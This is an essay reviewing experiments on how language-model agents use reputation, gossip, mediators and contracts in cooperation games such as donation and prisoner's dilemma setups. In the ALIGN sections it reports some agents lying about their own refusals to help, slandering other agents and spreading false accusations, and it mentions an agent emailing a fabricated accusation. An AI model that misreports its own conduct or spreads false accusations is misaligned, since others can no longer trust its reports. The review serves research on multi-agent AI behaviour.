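Theories of reputation assume that agents act on what they know about a stranger. Experimenters can test whether language-model agents do this by giving them an accurate record of the stranger's conduct and seeing how they use it. Because the record comes from the experimenter, the agents don't need to gossip and can't lie about what the stranger did.

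### Twelve agents over ten generations

In an early experiment of this kind, Vallinder and Hughes (*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, 2024) had 12 agents play a donation game for 12 rounds. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, half the agents were donors. Each donor could give up any amount, and the recipient got twice as much. Donors became recipients in the next round.

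Before playing, each agent wrote a one-sentence strategy, which the program then repeated in its prompts. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs each for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all now obsolete.

Donors saw what share of resources the recipient had given away in the previous round, and to which agent. They also saw what that agent had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. For example, a donor might see that the recipient had given Player 5 only 5% of its resources, but that Player 5 had given nothing to Player 8 in the round before. In that case, the small gift could have been a justified punishment.

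Claude agents gave more in later generations, GPT-4o agents gave less, and Gemini agents changed little. Runs of the same model also differed widely. Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs, where first-generation agents had given 50, 53 and 54% of their resources on average. It failed to grow in the two runs where they had given 44 and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum of initial generosity. That is plausible, but five runs are weak evidence for it. If initial generosity had no effect, the two runs where cooperation failed to grow would still be the two with the least generous first generations one time in ten.

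The measure of cooperation was the agents' average resources at the end, which exaggerates differences in generosity because gifts compound. The average would reach 30,720 units if every donor gave everything, but only about 394, or 1% of that, if every donor gave half.

In a second version, donors could also spend x units to destroy 2x units of the recipient's resources. With this option, Claude populations ended up richer and Gemini populations much poorer, while the wealth of GPT-4o populations changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, enough to cause large losses. Claude agents punished in 0.06%, a handful of times in the whole experiment, so their gains must have come from the threat of punishment, a change in the strategies they wrote, or chance.

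It is also unclear how much the record contributed to Claude's success. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so some of the increase may come from how the model rewrites advice. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the record from three steps to one, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and no longer grew among Gemini agents. This suggests that the record mattered, but they did not test a version without one.

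### Did the agents know when the game would end?

Zhu and colleagues object that this game has a finite number of rounds, so cooperation is not an equilibrium. That argument works only if the agents know which round is the last. Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents how many rounds there would be, so the agents could not reason backwards from round 12. But they also did not tell the agents the probability of another round, and without it nobody can calculate whether helping was in an agent's interest.

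The survival rule also discourages giving. An agent survives if it ends up richer than half of the others, and a gift makes the donor poorer and a rival richer. The prompt included this rule, although it gave the goal as finishing with as many units as possible.

Some pairs of agents must have met more than once, although the paper says none did. There were 12 rounds, and because roles alternate, an agent can only meet the six agents who are recipients when it is a donor. The repeat meetings probably had little effect, since the prompts did not mention donors' own earlier encounters.

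The experiment is therefore poor evidence that reputation makes cooperation rational for these agents. All three models faced the same rules and the same kind of record, so the experiment better supports the conclusion that models differ.

### Six models under six sets of rules

Tewolde and colleagues avoided several of these problems in *CoopEval*. They told agents that the continuation probability was 0.8, mixed different models in the same games, and included a version in which agents played only once and saw no history. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game, with the same rules as in the experiments on memory length.

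The researchers compared this one-shot baseline with five mechanisms, meaning additions to a game that can make cooperation an equilibrium:

- Under repetition, agents keep the same partners and see the last three rounds.
- Under simple reputation, partners change at random every round, and agents see what their current partner did in its last three rounds.
- Fuller reputation adds what the partner's earlier partners had done before, what their partners had done, and so on within the three-round window.
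- Under mediation, agents can let a third party choose their move. It follows a published plan that depends on how many players delegate to it.
- Under contracts, agents can agree on payments to one another that depend on their moves.

Games with repetition or reputation lasted 15 rounds. The researchers gave later rounds less weight, based on the chance that a game would reach them. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

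| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Fuller reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

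These scores measure payoffs, which relate to behaviour differently in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, every cooperative act adds the same amount to the group's total, so the score equals the cooperation rate (with early rounds counting for more). In the trust game, the two payoffs add up to 20 if player 1 invests and 8 if it doesn't, whatever player 2 does. The 0.67 under simple reputation therefore means player 1 invested about two-thirds of the time, but it doesn't directly measure whether player 2 shared. In the traveler's dilemma, the payoffs add up to twice the lower claim, so one player's low claim is enough to lower the pair's total.

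Without a mechanism, the newer models almost always defected, including the two that do not use extended reasoning. Any cooperation they showed under reputation is therefore probably a response to the mechanism. Only GPT-4o often cooperated without one, in about half of its decisions, though in the public goods game it did so in a fifth.

Simple reputation had only about half the effect of repetition, and it had none in the traveler's dilemma. Part of the problem began in the first round, before any agent had a record. All models except the Gemini ones defected in 50 to 100% of their opening moves in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, so many agents started with a bad reputation.

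Tewolde and colleagues also ran the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, but risky if the partner might not. Full cooperation earns each player 5 points. Agents averaged 3.67 points without a mechanism, 4.79 with repetition, 4.96 with simple reputation and 4.89 with fuller reputation. The models' trouble with reputation arose in games where an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, so it did not come from a general difficulty with changing partners or long records.

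### Why more information did not help

In theory, the fuller record should work better, because second-order assessment rules require it. In Tewolde and colleagues' proof that reputation can sustain cooperation, agents use such a rule, with no limit on how far back the record goes. In the experiment, however, fuller reputation scored lower than simple reputation in all four games.

They suggest that the models handle long histories badly, or that the prompt presented the history poorly. The format was demanding because each past match comes with the other player's earlier history, which contains further matches with histories of their own. In a two-player game, a window of k rounds produces 2^k − 1 entries for each player. When k = 3, the prompt lists seven entries for the agent and seven for its partner, or 14 in total.

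Many of these entries are duplicates. In the paper's example prompt, one defection by Agent 10 against Agent 9 appears four times, twice from each player's side. A model that roughly counts defections would greatly overestimate how often Agent 10 defected.

If length were the main problem, a window of four rounds, with 30 entries, should do even more harm. The researchers varied the window and the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma, where the score equals the cooperation rate:

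| Rounds visible | Continuation probability | Repetition | Simple reputation | Fuller reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Fuller reputation did better than simple reputation in two of the five settings, and it did no worse with four visible rounds than with three. Its average was lower in the main results, but the trust game accounts for almost two-thirds of that gap. It is therefore safer to conclude that the extra information did not bring the benefit that theory allows for than that more information hurts in general.

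Vallinder and Hughes found the opposite: their agents cooperated more when they saw a three-step record than a one-step record. The format may explain this, because each record was a single chain of at most three short statements, which contained second-order information without repetition. The result could also be due to chance, since there were only five runs per condition and large differences between runs.

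Individual models also behaved erratically. Under simple reputation, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 0.13 in the prisoner's dilemma at a continuation probability of 0.8, but 0.76 at 0.7. Each combination had only three runs, and because partners were assigned at random, a few early defections could affect everyone.

### Partners who had just cooperated

Surprisingly, when agents could see a partner's record, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. They defected against 80 to 100% of partners who had just defected.

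The comparison mixes the effect of the partner's last move with everything else that changes after the first round, so it does not establish that a good record is worse than none. Partners lack a history only in the first round, when nobody has defected yet. By the time an agent meets a partner who has just cooperated, the agent may have been exploited itself, and its own past is in the prompt. The partner may also have defected one or two rounds earlier, which the prompt would show.

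The agents' written reasoning fits this explanation. They mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation, more than under any other mechanism. They sometimes cited reciprocity as a reason for their choices when they kept the same partner, but not when partners changed. A model that knows its partner will change may see little point in rewarding the current one, even though others will observe the reward.

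### Mediators and contracts

Mediation and contracts did better, and both change what an agent can gain in a single round. A useful mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for the one who delegates if the other doesn't. An agent whose partner delegates gets 2 points for delegating and 1 for defecting on its own, so it doesn't need to trust its partner or think about later rounds.

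A contract can go further by making cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. Suppose each player who cooperates receives 2 points from the other. Two cooperators still get 2 points each because the transfers cancel out. An agent that defects against a cooperator keeps only 1 of its 3 points, while an agent that cooperates with a defector gets 2 points instead of 0.

Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and all of them voted on which to use. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as not contributing, whatever the others did. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90% of the time. Weaker models had more trouble with mediation. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the mediator was sound.

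The ranking does not show that contracts are the best choice in practice, because the experiment supplied a mediator that always followed its plan and payments that nobody could refuse to make after signing. Agents that meet on the open internet may have neither. Repetition and reputation require only that agents can see what happened before, though a real reputation system also needs someone to keep the record accurate.

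Contracts can also leave an agent that signs them worse off. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. The group as a whole did well, so Claude was in effect giving points to the others. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under this mechanism.

### Selection among the models

The scores so far come from a population in which every model is equally common, but users might abandon models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by increasing the share of better-earning models over 1,000 steps. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition, from 0.70 to 1.00 under mediation and from 0.80 to 1.00 under contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

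Repetition ended up scoring almost as high as the mechanisms that rely on binding commitments. Its initial score was low largely because of models that played badly and that selection would remove.

The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation. It requires a table of what each model earns against each other model, which makes little sense when partners change every round and treat an agent according to what it did to others. Results under reputation might also have improved a great deal. They might equally have got worse, because the models that earned the most under reputation were not the ones that did best elsewhere. Qwen had the highest average under simple reputation, and Gemini without reasoning had the lowest but came first under repetition. The averages do not show whether Qwen earned its points by cooperating or by exploiting others.

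Finding out would require new games in populations with different proportions of each model. Until then, the fair comparison is 0.59 for repetition against 0.32 for reputation, both with all six models present.

### A ready-made reputation score

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer response to reputation. It tested five small open models: three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think) and two instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B), which do not produce long reasoning before they answer.

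In each trial, the model played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with a stranger, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. The prompt gave the stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, and a short list of recent moves that matched it. Like Nowak and Sigmund's image score, the score rose by one for each cooperation (C) and fell by one for each defection (D), so the record C C C D C gave a stranger +3.

The main measure is how much more often the models cooperated with strangers who scored from +3 to +5 than with strangers who scored from −5 to −3. The difference was 53 percentage points for the reasoning models and 37 for the instruction-tuned ones. Because the researchers assigned the scores, this is good evidence that the models responded to the record.

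It is weaker evidence that they did so strategically, since a model maximizing only its own points would defect against everyone in a single-round game. These models acted more like people who think good conduct deserves a good response.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether the models cooperated more when their own reputation was at stake. In half of the trials, they told the model that future opponents would see its choice and that its score would go up or down by 1. In the other half, they told it that the choice was anonymous. The reasoning models cooperated 12 percentage points more often when the choice was public, and the instruction-tuned models 4 points more often. At some scores, the instruction-tuned models cooperated more when the choice was anonymous.

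Both effects are much smaller than the effect of the stranger's score. The models responded more to a stranger's past behavior than to how others might later judge their own, although only the latter gives a self-interested agent a reason to cooperate. When their choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes defected more often against strangers with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners.

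### Telling models to think about the long term

The reasoning models often worked out the best move as if only one round mattered. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns an average of 3p points and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always more. Qwen made this calculation in the middle of a 30-round game, when its move could still influence what the partner did next.

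Jung and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompt reminding models that the best move for one round may not bring the highest total. They tested this reminder in games with a fixed partner who was either generous or extortionate. Generous partners kept cooperating as long as the model did and sometimes forgave a defection. Extortionate partners opened with a defection and occasionally defected even after both players had cooperated.

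Without the reminder, Qwen cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous partners than with extortionate ones. With the reminder, the difference was 80 points, mostly because Qwen kept cooperating with the generous partners. The reminder hardly affected Llama, which cooperated slightly more with extortionate partners than with generous ones in both versions. The paper's summary table makes the effect on reasoning models look larger because it compares Qwen's 80-point difference with the reminder to the 29-point average for all three reasoning models without it.

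The paper concludes that reminding reasoning models of their future reputation restores cooperation. The experiments do not support this, because the added sentence does not mention reputation and the researchers did not use it in the reputation test. The sentence might help there too, but only if the model expects future partners to see its choice. The agents in these games also knew which round was last, which Vallinder and Hughes did not tell their agents.

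### Can both results be right?

Agents in Jung and colleagues' experiment clearly favoured strangers with good records, but reputation did little to increase cooperation in Tewolde and colleagues' games. The first study measured how differently agents treat partners with good and bad records, while the second measured how well a whole population does, so the findings conflict less than they seem to.

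An invented example shows how agents can tell partners apart and still rarely cooperate. Suppose 90% of agents cooperate in the first round. After that, they cooperate with 63% of partners who cooperated in the previous round and with 10% of those who defected, a difference of 53 percentage points, as with the reasoning models. If p is the cooperation rate in one round, the rate in the next is

0.63p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.53p.

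The rate falls from 90% to 58%, 41% and 32%, and settles at about 21% (0.10/0.47), because each refusal gives the refusing agent a bad record, which leads to further refusals. Jung and colleagues' agents could not set off such a decline because the experimenters supplied good and bad records in equal numbers, and nothing a model did affected the next stranger's score.

The same decline may explain an odd result in the table of settings above. Under simple reputation, agents cooperated more when the game was less likely to continue, although theory predicts the reverse. The score gives early rounds more weight when the continuation probability is low. In the invented example, identical behavior over 15 rounds would give a weighted average of 0.54 at a continuation probability of 0.7, 0.46 at 0.8 and 0.38 at 0.9. The scores in the experiment were 0.54, 0.41 and 0.32. The example's numbers are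 mostly made up, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the weighting caused the result, but it shows that the agents need not have misunderstood the incentive. Cooperation rates for each round would show whether the weighting was the cause.

Disagreement remains about whether a good record gets an agent more cooperation than no record, and neither experiment tests this well. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, agents had no record only in the first round, so the effect of lacking a record can't be separated from the effect of it being the first round. Jung and colleagues included trials without any information about the stranger, in which the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20%. But their set of 1,010 trials contained only ten of these, too few for a reliable baseline.

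The choice of models probably matters too. The small reasoning models cooperated fairly often in a single round, even with nothing to gain from it, while the newer models in *CoopEval* almost never did. A model that always defects in single rounds would treat strangers with good and bad records alike in Jung and colleagues' private trials, however well it understood the records. Running the newer models through the same trials would show whether they respond to reputation when doing so cannot benefit them.

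The studies also presented the record differently. Jung and colleagues named the game, labelled the moves C and D, and summed up the stranger in one number whose meaning was obvious. Tewolde and colleagues used the neutral labels A0 and A1 and gave agents a log to judge for themselves. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation dropped sharply when agents exchanged ones and zeros as reputation signals without being told which was good. Ye and colleagues found that the layout of instructions alone can change cooperation by more than 70 percentage points. These findings are further reasons not to attribute the whole difference to the models.

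It is also uncertain whether agents generally cooperate more with a fixed partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most models cooperated at high rates over 100 rounds when their opponents kept changing, and slightly less when they kept the same opponent. The people in the comparison data cooperated more with a fixed opponent. This result does not directly contradict the advantage of repetition over reputation in *CoopEval*, because changing an agent's opponents does not by itself give it a record of each new one.

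An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the models and the game fixed and varying only the record. In the same round, some agents would meet a stranger whose record shows three cooperative moves, others a stranger with three defections, and others a stranger with no history. Half of the agents would see the record as a log of moves and half would see it as a score. If agents treated the cooperative stranger no better than the one with no history, a self-interested agent would gain nothing by earning a good reputation.

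## Gossip, partner choice and reputations written by the agents

Outside an experiment, there may be no accurate record of every move, so agents have to tell each other what happened. Gossip is a message about an agent's conduct sent to others who did not see it. It can include reasons and judgements that a log of moves lacks, but it can also be false. Agents may also use what they hear to decide whom to interact with again, a freedom researchers call partner choice.

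### How RepuNet works

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), by Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), presents RepuNet, a system that combines gossip and partner choice. The agents write the reputations themselves in response to prompts, and no fixed formula calculates them from conduct.

Suppose two agents, Aisha and Liam, play a prisoner's dilemma in which Aisha cooperates and Liam defects. RepuNet then takes Aisha through these steps:

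1. Aisha writes a short assessment of Liam's trustworthiness, helpfulness and competence, and spreads a total of 1 over five grades from "very bad" to "very good". RepuNet represents the result as a score from −1 to 1. If Aisha has assessed Liam before, the prompt includes the old assessment and asks for an update.
2. Aisha updates a similar assessment of itself.
3. Aisha decides whether to form or keep a tie with Liam, which makes Liam a possible partner in later rounds.
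4. Aisha decides whether to gossip about Liam and, if so, picks one listener.
5. The listener rates the message's credibility on a five-point scale, considering Aisha's reputation and how much earlier gossip it found unbelievable. It then updates its own assessment of Liam. If it already has a tie with Liam, it decides whether to keep it.

A listener cannot form a tie with an agent it has never met, so gossip can end a relationship but cannot start one.

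Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, in three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. In the second, residents decided whether to join a programme that reduces electricity demand but makes them somewhat less comfortable. In the third, a trustee proposed how to split the returns on an investment. If the investor agreed, its money doubled, and the trustee could then keep or break the agreement. In every scenario, the prompts described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic.

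The table shows the percentage of cooperative outcomes in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| No gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| No written reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

The agents in the last row still remembered their interactions and could still form ties, but cooperation collapsed. Two other models gave similar results in the prisoner's dilemma. Qwen3 plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash both cooperated 95% of the time with RepuNet, but without it Qwen3 plus cooperated 10% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25%.

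Written reputations made most of the difference. Taking away gossip alone lowered cooperation by only two to four percentage points, which is about as much as the results varied between runs. Gossip seems to have helped more when agents had no written reputations, raising cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 9% to 46%, although those runs varied widely. (Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% without reputations, but their own table shows this only for agents that also lacked gossip.)

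Gossip may have added little to the full system because agents could meet the same partners again and judge them from experience, and because each message reached only one listener. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, found that the reach of gossip affects cooperation, though their agents learn by trial and error and do not use language models.

### Reputation or partner choice?

Partner choice could raise cooperation by letting cooperators find each other. In RepuNet, agents with high scores did form dense clusters and left those with low scores isolated. But if all agents play equally often, this sorting alone cannot produce the results in the table. If ten altruists always cooperate and ten selfish agents never do, the cooperation rate is 50% regardless of who plays whom. For the rate to reach 93%, the selfish agents must have cooperated in at least 86% of their decisions. Similarly,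 a rate of 9% means that the altruistic agents cooperated at most 18% of the time.

The selfish agents may instead have cooperated because they expected to lose partners otherwise. The experiment cannot rule this out, because agents could form and cut ties in all four conditions. Partner choice without written reputations was clearly not enough, but the reputations may have worked only because agents could also choose their partners. Giving RepuNet agents random partners would test this.

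RepuNet's prompts may also have had an effect. After every encounter, an agent has to rate its own inclination to help and cooperate, which could encourage helpfulness even if no other agent responded to its reputation. Testing a version in which agents assess only themselves would show how much this matters.

### Do agents prefer good news?

Ren and colleagues also report that the agents, unlike people, mostly shared positive gossip. In the energy-saving scenario, a sentiment classifier rated about 90% of the messages as positive, and agents that were the subject of more gossip had better reputations.

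This is weak evidence of a preference. About 85% of agents were participating in the programme by the end, so most of the conduct they could gossip about was good. Agents that gossiped about everyone equally would also have produced mostly positive messages. Establishing a preference would require comparing how often an agent gossips after good and bad experiences. The finding also comes from a single scenario, and the prompt described sharing one's view with a friend as potentially "constructive", which may have discouraged complaints.

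If agents hold back bad news about others, reputations will be less useful for avoiding defectors, because an agent that nobody gossips about could either be unknown or have a history of defecting.

### ALIGN: public gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on altruistic agents that the experimenters put into the population. The population does include such agents, but they were also present when cooperation collapsed, so they alone cannot explain the improvement. RepuNet may still need them, since some agents have to cooperate before any can earn a good reputation. Ren and colleagues report no run with only selfish agents.

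Zhu and colleagues instructed every agent in their own system, ALIGN, to maximise its own long-term payoff. They tested it mainly in the one-sided donation game described earlier, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5. After each decision, the recipient, who is the only witness, chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and writes a public message about the donor. The message joins a permanent log, which later donors see in full before deciding whether to help. The program picks the partners, so ALIGN, unlike RepuNet, tests reputation without partner choice.

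Each game had nine agents and 36 donation decisions, so each agent was a donor four times. Agents were told in their prompts that the game would either continue indefinitely, with a discount factor of 0.99, or end after a known number of rounds. Zhu and colleagues also used a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, in which both players wrote about each other. The table shows cooperation rates in percent, averaged over five runs. Only the third column is for games with a known end.

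| Model | Donation, no gossip | Donation, gossip | Donation, gossip, known end | Prisoner's dilemma, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0 | 94 | 0 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 17 |
| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
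| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 95 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 49 |

In ALIGN, gossip greatly increased cooperation in the donation game for all eight models, six of which never helped without it. The effect was much larger than in RepuNet, probably because ALIGN's agents never meet a partner twice and have no other way to learn about their partners. Gossip also increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for most models, but GPT-4o mini already cooperated 91% of the time without it.

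The prompts made the purpose of gossip rather obvious. They told donors that the recipient's message would be permanent and visible to all future agents, and they explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium. Leaving out the equilibrium explanation lowered the average cooperation rate in the donation game only from 86% to 83%, but the rates of individual models changed a lot. Gemini's rose from 60% to 91%, and Llama's fell from 94% to 58%.

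Zhu and colleagues also tested ALIGN in a market with six sellers and six buyers, where sellers could save money by supplying low-quality goods and buyers could post reviews. Sellers run by DeepSeek's reasoning model chose high quality 99% of the time with reviews and 11% without them, while those run by o4-mini did so about 80% of the time in both cases. In an investment game, gossip raised the share of money that DeepSeek's reasoning model invested from zero to 70%, but Kimi K2 invested nothing with or without gossip.

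### Reasoning and chat models

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while chat models often cooperate even when it does not benefit them. Earlier research had suggested instead that reasoning makes models less cooperative.

With gossip, both groups of models cooperated about 86% of the time in the donation game without a known end. When the game had a known end, so that the best strategy in theory was to defect throughout, the reasoning models almost never helped, but GPT-4o mini helped 96% of the time and Llama 54%.

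Lowering the discount factor also tests whether the agents respond to incentives. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, helping can be worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 0.2. At 0.1, three of the four reasoning models helped in at most 4% of decisions, but the fourth, Kimi K2, helped in 52%. The chat models ranged from 24% to 100%. At 0.5, where helping can be worthwhile, o4-mini helped 97% of the time and DeepSeek with reasoning 80%. Llama's rate went from 24% at 0.1 to 1% at 0.5 and 94% at 0.99, which does not fit any sensible response to incentives.

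Comparing groups of different models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a better comparison because it can run with reasoning on or off. In both modes, it defected when there was no gossip and when the donation game had a known end. Reasoning raised its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 68% to 100%. At a discount factor of 0.1, it helped in 27% of decisions without reasoning and in none with it. Reasoning therefore improved this model's response to incentives, but the model already responded to most of them without it.

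When gossiping in the donation game, reasoning models mostly criticised defectors, while chat models mostly described them neutrally. Zhu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models use gossip more actively to deter defection. However, the difference in tone nearly disappeared in the prisoner's dilemma, where reasoning models used a negative tone for 42.6% of defections and chat models for 38.2%.

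### Defectors and slanderers

A reputation system has to work even when some agents abuse it. Zhu and colleagues first added an agent that always defected and never wrote messages. The other agents helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. Since no two agents met twice, the drop in help must have come mainly from gossip.

The test was easier, though, because the defector stayed silent. A defector that reported every refusal could damage the reputations of the donors who punish it, but donors could refuse this one without any risk.

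A harder test used two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Zhu and colleagues count this as resistance to slander, but the comparison doesn't show how much the slander reduced the regular agents' earnings. If an attack halved everyone's earnings, the regular agents could still earn more than the attackers. Measuring the loss would require comparing the regular agents' earnings with those in a population without attackers.

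Zhu and colleagues say the agents' resistance comes from checking gossip against their own experience. In the donation game, however, an agent has no experience of its current partner, so it can only judge the source of a message, for instance by noticing that the source once refused to help it or lied about it. An agent that has never met the attackers would have to rely on contradictions in the log.

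Some agents also spread falsehoods without being told to. A Gemini agent publicly praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused to help. A Qwen agent received help, announced that the donor had defected and advised everyone to withhold cooperation. Neither agent had anything to gain from lying, so these messages may have been errors, but a false accusation harms the donor whether or not it is deliberate.

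### Self-reports and simple signals

Zhu and colleagues changed the messages in two more tests. In one, donors could supplement the recipient's report with their own account of what they had done. In the other, recipients could send only a 0 or a 1, and were either told or not told that 1 means approval. The table shows the percentage of cooperation in the donation game, and its last column shows the share of self-reports that were true.

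| Model | Words | 0 or 1, meaning stated | 0 or 1, meaning not stated | Words and self-reports | True self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 94 | 100 | 87 | 73 | 88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 100 | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 47 | 26 | 71 | 90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 81 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
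| o4-mini | 98 | 99 | 20 | 94 | 97 |
| Kimi K2 | 73 | 56 | 3 | 22 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 36 |

Self-reports hardly affected the strongest models but ruined cooperation in three others. Judging by its figures, Llama lied about almost every refusal, assuming that donors who helped reported this truthfully. One Qwen donor reasoned that the recipient's report would contradict its own, but that later agents might not know which to believe. It then refused to help and claimed to have helped. Zhu and colleagues describe ALIGN as robust to such lies, which is fair for five of the eight models.

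They also conclude that simple signals cannot fully replace words, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Once agents knew what the signals meant, four of the eight models cooperated about as much as with words or slightly more. The other four cooperated less, but their results varied considerably, and five runs are too few to establish most of these differences. Agreement on what a signal means mattered much more. Average cooperation was 43% without it, 77% when the prompt stated the meaning, and 86% with words. Words may help mainly because agents already agree that praise is good.

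### Who corrects false gossip?

False gossip does less harm if others challenge it. Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026), in *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, compared gossip on Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post, with gossip on PTT, a bulletin board used by people in Taiwan. The study counted a post as gossip if it evaluated someone outside the conversation. Excluding talk about human celebrities, gossip was 2.6 to 6 times rarer on Moltbook than on PTT, depending on whether the count included automated posts.

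The agents also challenged gossip less often than people did. Among gossip threads with relevant replies, 21.3% on Moltbook contained a challenge, compared with 65.1% on PTT, where the users are human. When an early reply agreed with the original post, no later reply challenged the post in 83.6% of Moltbook threads and 44.7% of PTT threads. The size of the gap is uncertain because a language model classified the replies. After Hua and colleagues corrected for the model's errors in several ways, challenges were still 1.5 to 3.6 times more common on PTT.

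Fewer challenges may not mean that agents let more falsehoods stand, since nobody checked whether the gossip was true. Agents more often backed up gossip about their peers with a quotation or document (36.8%, compared with 8.7% on PTT), and well-documented claims may deserve fewer challenges. The topics also differed, as nearly all the human gossip about peers concerned partners and love interests. Still, designers should not assume that agents will correct each other. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent emailed a fabricated accusation against a person to its entire mailing list. Zhu and colleagues themselves call for safeguards against false gossip and unfair exclusion.

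### When past loyalty predicts nothing

Reputation is useful only if past conduct helps to predict future conduct. It mostly does not in *The Resistance: Avalon*, a board game about hidden loyalties. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied agents running on GPT-5.1 over 188 games of *Avalon*.

In the five-player version, three players are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other, and one good player, Merlin, also knows who they are but has to hide it. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. Team members then secretly choose success or failure. Good players must choose success, and a single failure ruins the mission. The good side wins after three successful missions, unless the evil side then correctly identifies Merlin. The evil side also wins if three missions fail.

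After each game, the program revealed all roles, and each agent wrote down observations about the others. These notes appeared in that agent's prompts in later games. But the program assigned roles at random each game, so an ordinary good player should start by giving each of the other four players a 50% chance of being evil, however loyal they were in earlier games.

Reputations nevertheless seemed to influence whom the agents chose for their teams. In a tournament of 50 games with the same five players, Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes from the first 20 games. Alice had 76, Diana 63, Bob 42 and Eve 29. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana together joined approved teams 150 times, 46% more than the 103 times for Bob and Eve. The difference was 38% after excluding cases where leaders chose themselves.

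This result comes from one tournament and compares two players with two others. Even if reputation had no effect, the better-regarded pair would come out ahead about half the time. The size of the gap is more informative, but it could have other explanations. Alice and Diana may by chance have been good more often in the later games, and a player who acts loyally in the current game should get on more teams. Ellawela does not report a comparison that controls for current roles.

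The names may also have mattered, because they stayed the same throughout and every player ran on the same model. Eve, for example, is the usual name for the eavesdropper in cryptography textbooks. Ellawela also ran games without memory, and counting how often each name joined a team in those games would help check this.

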